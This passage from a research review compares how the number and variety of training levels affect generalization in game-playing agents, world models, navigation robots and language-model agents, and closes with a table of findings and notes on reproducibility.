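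Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels. This is plausible, since a MiniGrid agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells, encoded as symbols, with no artwork or backgrounds to memorize. But the Procgen agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, while the MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps with a method that combined imitation and a bonus for exploring. The gap closed at 10,000 levels in Procgen and 1,000 in MiniGrid, so the agents had a similar amount of practice per level (20,000 steps in Procgen and 10,000 to 20,000 in MiniGrid). MiniGrid agents might therefore need more levels if they trained for longer.

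A test in *Super Mario Bros.* used much larger training sets. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels, with the same total number of steps for each set. All the agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing the level. "Killers" earned extra for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unseen levels that each agent won at least once in ten attempts:

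| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Training on more levels helped a great deal at first, but the killer agent got worse beyond 10,000 levels. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting is riskier than running and takes more practice on each level, which the killer no longer got when the same training time had to cover 50,000 levels. They didn't test this by training the killer for longer. They also don't report scores on the training levels, so the experiment shows better play on new levels but doesn't measure the generalization gap.

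### World models trained on mazes

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done so far. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained world models on recordings from either 128 or 32,000 generated mazes, which varied in layout, textures and object placement. Every training set had 320 million frames, or 2.5 million per maze with 128 mazes and 10,000 per maze with 32,000.

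The researchers measured how closely the predicted picture matched the real one in decibels, where 3 more decibels means about half the squared error. These are the scores for predicting the next frame after the model had seen 10,000 frames of a maze:

| Training mazes | Frames per recording | Training mazes (dB) | Unseen mazes (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 26.00 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 |
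| 128 | 100 | 21.77 | 19.63 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 20.48 | 20.31 |

With long recordings, the gap fell from 4.5 decibels to 0.4. Dreamer, an older world model design, also improved with long recordings, and its score on unseen mazes rose from 13.5 to 22.1.

This experiment also avoids a weakness of the offline Procgen study, which used a different demonstrator for each number of levels. Here, the same route-finding program, with random moves mixed in, produced all the recordings, so the improvement can't have come from a better demonstrator.

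Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could predict what happens in a maze. It could recognize the maze as one it has stored, or it could learn the maze's layout from the frames it has just seen. They derived a limit on the error of each method. In simplified form, with N training environments and T frames of context,

recognition error ≤ a(N − 1)/√T + d

learning error ≤ b/√T

where a is a constant, b grows with the complexity of the environment, and d is the error of the stored model that best fits the new environment. More context reduces the other terms but not d, so a model that relies on recognition keeps making errors in a maze unlike any it has stored. As N grows, recognition also becomes harder, which favors learning from context.

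The results fit this account. After a single frame, the model trained on 128 mazes did slightly better than the one trained on 32,000, even on unseen mazes, but after ten frames the 32,000-maze model was ahead. When the researchers shuffled some of the earlier frames, the 32,000-maze model's performance dropped more, so it was relying more on recent frames. This resembles the difference between an agent that recognizes its training levels and one with a general skill, though most of the Procgen agents had no memory and could not learn a level's layout as they played.

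The variety of the environments mattered as well as their number. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, in environments that varied in gravity, the two masses and the pole's length. Sixteen environments from a wide range of settings worked about as well as 8,000 from a narrow range, with the same amount of data. Using 8,000 from the wide range worked much better than either.

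Repetition alone can also worsen a model's predictions in new environments. In one experiment, a model trained on four cart-pole environments predicted unseen ones considerably better early in training than at the end. The number of environments didn't change, so the extra practice must have made the difference. This supports the suspicion that repeated practice on each level causes some of the gap in the level-count experiments.

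### Which generator makes the maps?

Adding seeds gives an agent more levels of the same kind. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, instead varied the generator. They trained a simulated robot with a laser scanner to drive to a goal on maps from four generators. One generator scattered obstacles in open space, one built mazes, one built irregular networks of passages, and one fitted tiles together into warehouses, caverns and other layouts.

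Four policies each trained on one kind of map, and a fifth trained on all four. Each trained with PPO for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps, and the researchers repeated each condition three times. They then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table shows the percentage of maps on which the robot reached the goal:

| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Average |
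|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The robot trained on an endless supply of open maps drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7 percent of mazes. The maze-trained robot did much better on open maps, but it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

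The combined policy matched or nearly matched each specialist on that specialist's kind of map, with only about a quarter as much training on it. The combined policy had trained on maps from all four generators, so its average of 91.5 percent doesn't show that it could handle a new kind of map. A stricter test would be to train a policy on three of the generators and test it on the fourth.

Training in varied environments wasn't enough for the robot to navigate mazes reliably. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues added directions from a route planner to a policy trained on all four generators, and its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3 to 98.8 percent.

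### Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

In recent experiments with language models, more varied training environments also improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, but the environments were less like game levels. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three things that researchers call "environment scaling": collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. Adding Procgen seeds is like adding tasks under the same rules, while most of the language-model experiments also add new rules or tools.

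The clearest evidence that training on more types of problem helps models solve unfamiliar types comes from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 400 programs that each generate one type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types, with otherwise identical training, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other types. Every model did better as the number of types grew. Each program can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on few types had not run out of new ones.

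Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and there was only one set of each size, so the results for one or four types could depend on which types the researchers picked. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 types after its original training had stopped helping much, and its average on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power.

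*EnvFactory* (2026) describes agents that learn to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 generated environments. Scores on a separate tool-use test rose with the number of environments for models of three sizes. The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

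Goldie and colleagues used a language model to revise another agent's instructions 30 times, drawing on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different machine learning research tasks. The agent's underlying model stayed the same. On new tasks from familiar fields, the agent's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose from 965 to 1,067. On tasks from fields not used in the revisions, it rose from 983 to 1,024. A 41-point lead means winning about 56 percent of comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for transfer to new fields is weak.

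Agents can sometimes generalize from a single generated world. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes language models that learned to search for answers about a fictional universe. The models performed similarly in a new universe and in another ten times as large. Neither shared any facts with the training data, so the models couldn't have relied on memorized answers. This is consistent with the level-count results, because one universe supplies many questions, and each question is closer to a game level than the universe is.

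Some projects choose new environments according to what the agent gets wrong. *Agent-World* (2026) has 1,978 environments and a program that looks for the agent's weak areas and generates more tasks there. This resembles regret-based training, but it was not designed to separate an intended goal from a proxy goal. Li, Jin and colleagues note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) that researchers have done little to measure the diversity of environments and have not yet established how performance scales with the number of environments.

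### The findings side by side

The Procgen column in the table below includes the original CoinRun. "Untested" means that no experiment described so far included the test, though others may have.

| Finding | Procgen | Crafter | NetHack | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More levels shrink the gap | Yes, in almost every game and in offline learning | Untested; studies changed objects' looks and numbers instead | Yes, in two early-game tasks | Yes, in MiniGrid, other mazes and world models; language-model studies mostly report only test scores |
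| A small share of distinguishing cases corrects the goal | Largely, with 2 percent of CoinRun levels; the original failure has three reproductions | Untested | Untested | Yes, in three maze games modeled on Procgen, but the share needed varies |
| Varied training makes features interpretable | One small CoinRun study; a Heist agent is a possible exception | Untested | Untested | No clear benefit from more data in image models |
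| Separate actor and critic networks specialize | Yes for the critic with three algorithms; clear for the actor only with PPO | Untested | Untested | No independent test |

The first row is the fullest partly because the experiment is simple. A researcher only has to change the number of seeds and compare two scores. Testing the second finding requires building levels that separate two goals, the third requires a way to judge features, and the fourth requires estimates of the information in each network.

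Shared code is another reason to be cautious, even about the well-filled cells. Projects that use the same defaults can agree because they share the same quirk. Nine of the Procgen projects that Keshari inspected didn't explicitly choose how the agent picks actions during testing. Three inherited the rule from a default setting, and six from the training code. Those six also report a running average of test scores collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the agent.

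Most Procgen agents also use some version of the IMPALA network, which Keshari calls the standard choice, so a tendency of that network could be mistaken for a general fact about agents. This is less of a concern for the coin result, which Shah and colleagues reproduced with a different algorithm and network. The world-model results also reduce the concern for the first row, because they come from networks of a very different design.

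Exact reproductions seem to be rare. Armstrong and colleagues closely repeated the coin experiment, but no one appears to have done the same for the ratings of CoinRun features or the thresholds in the maze games. Published graphs can also make it look as if a result has been repeated more often than it has. The Procgen curves that Andres and colleagues set beside their MiniGrid results are the original ones from Cobbe and colleagues, so they aren't a second measurement.

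The empty Crafter cell in the first row would be fairly easy to fill. Most Crafter agents never train on a fixed set of worlds, but *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes agents that first trained in a single fixed Crafter world and were then placed in random ones. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 fixed worlds, and scoring the agents on both the training worlds and new ones, would produce a level-count curve for Crafter.
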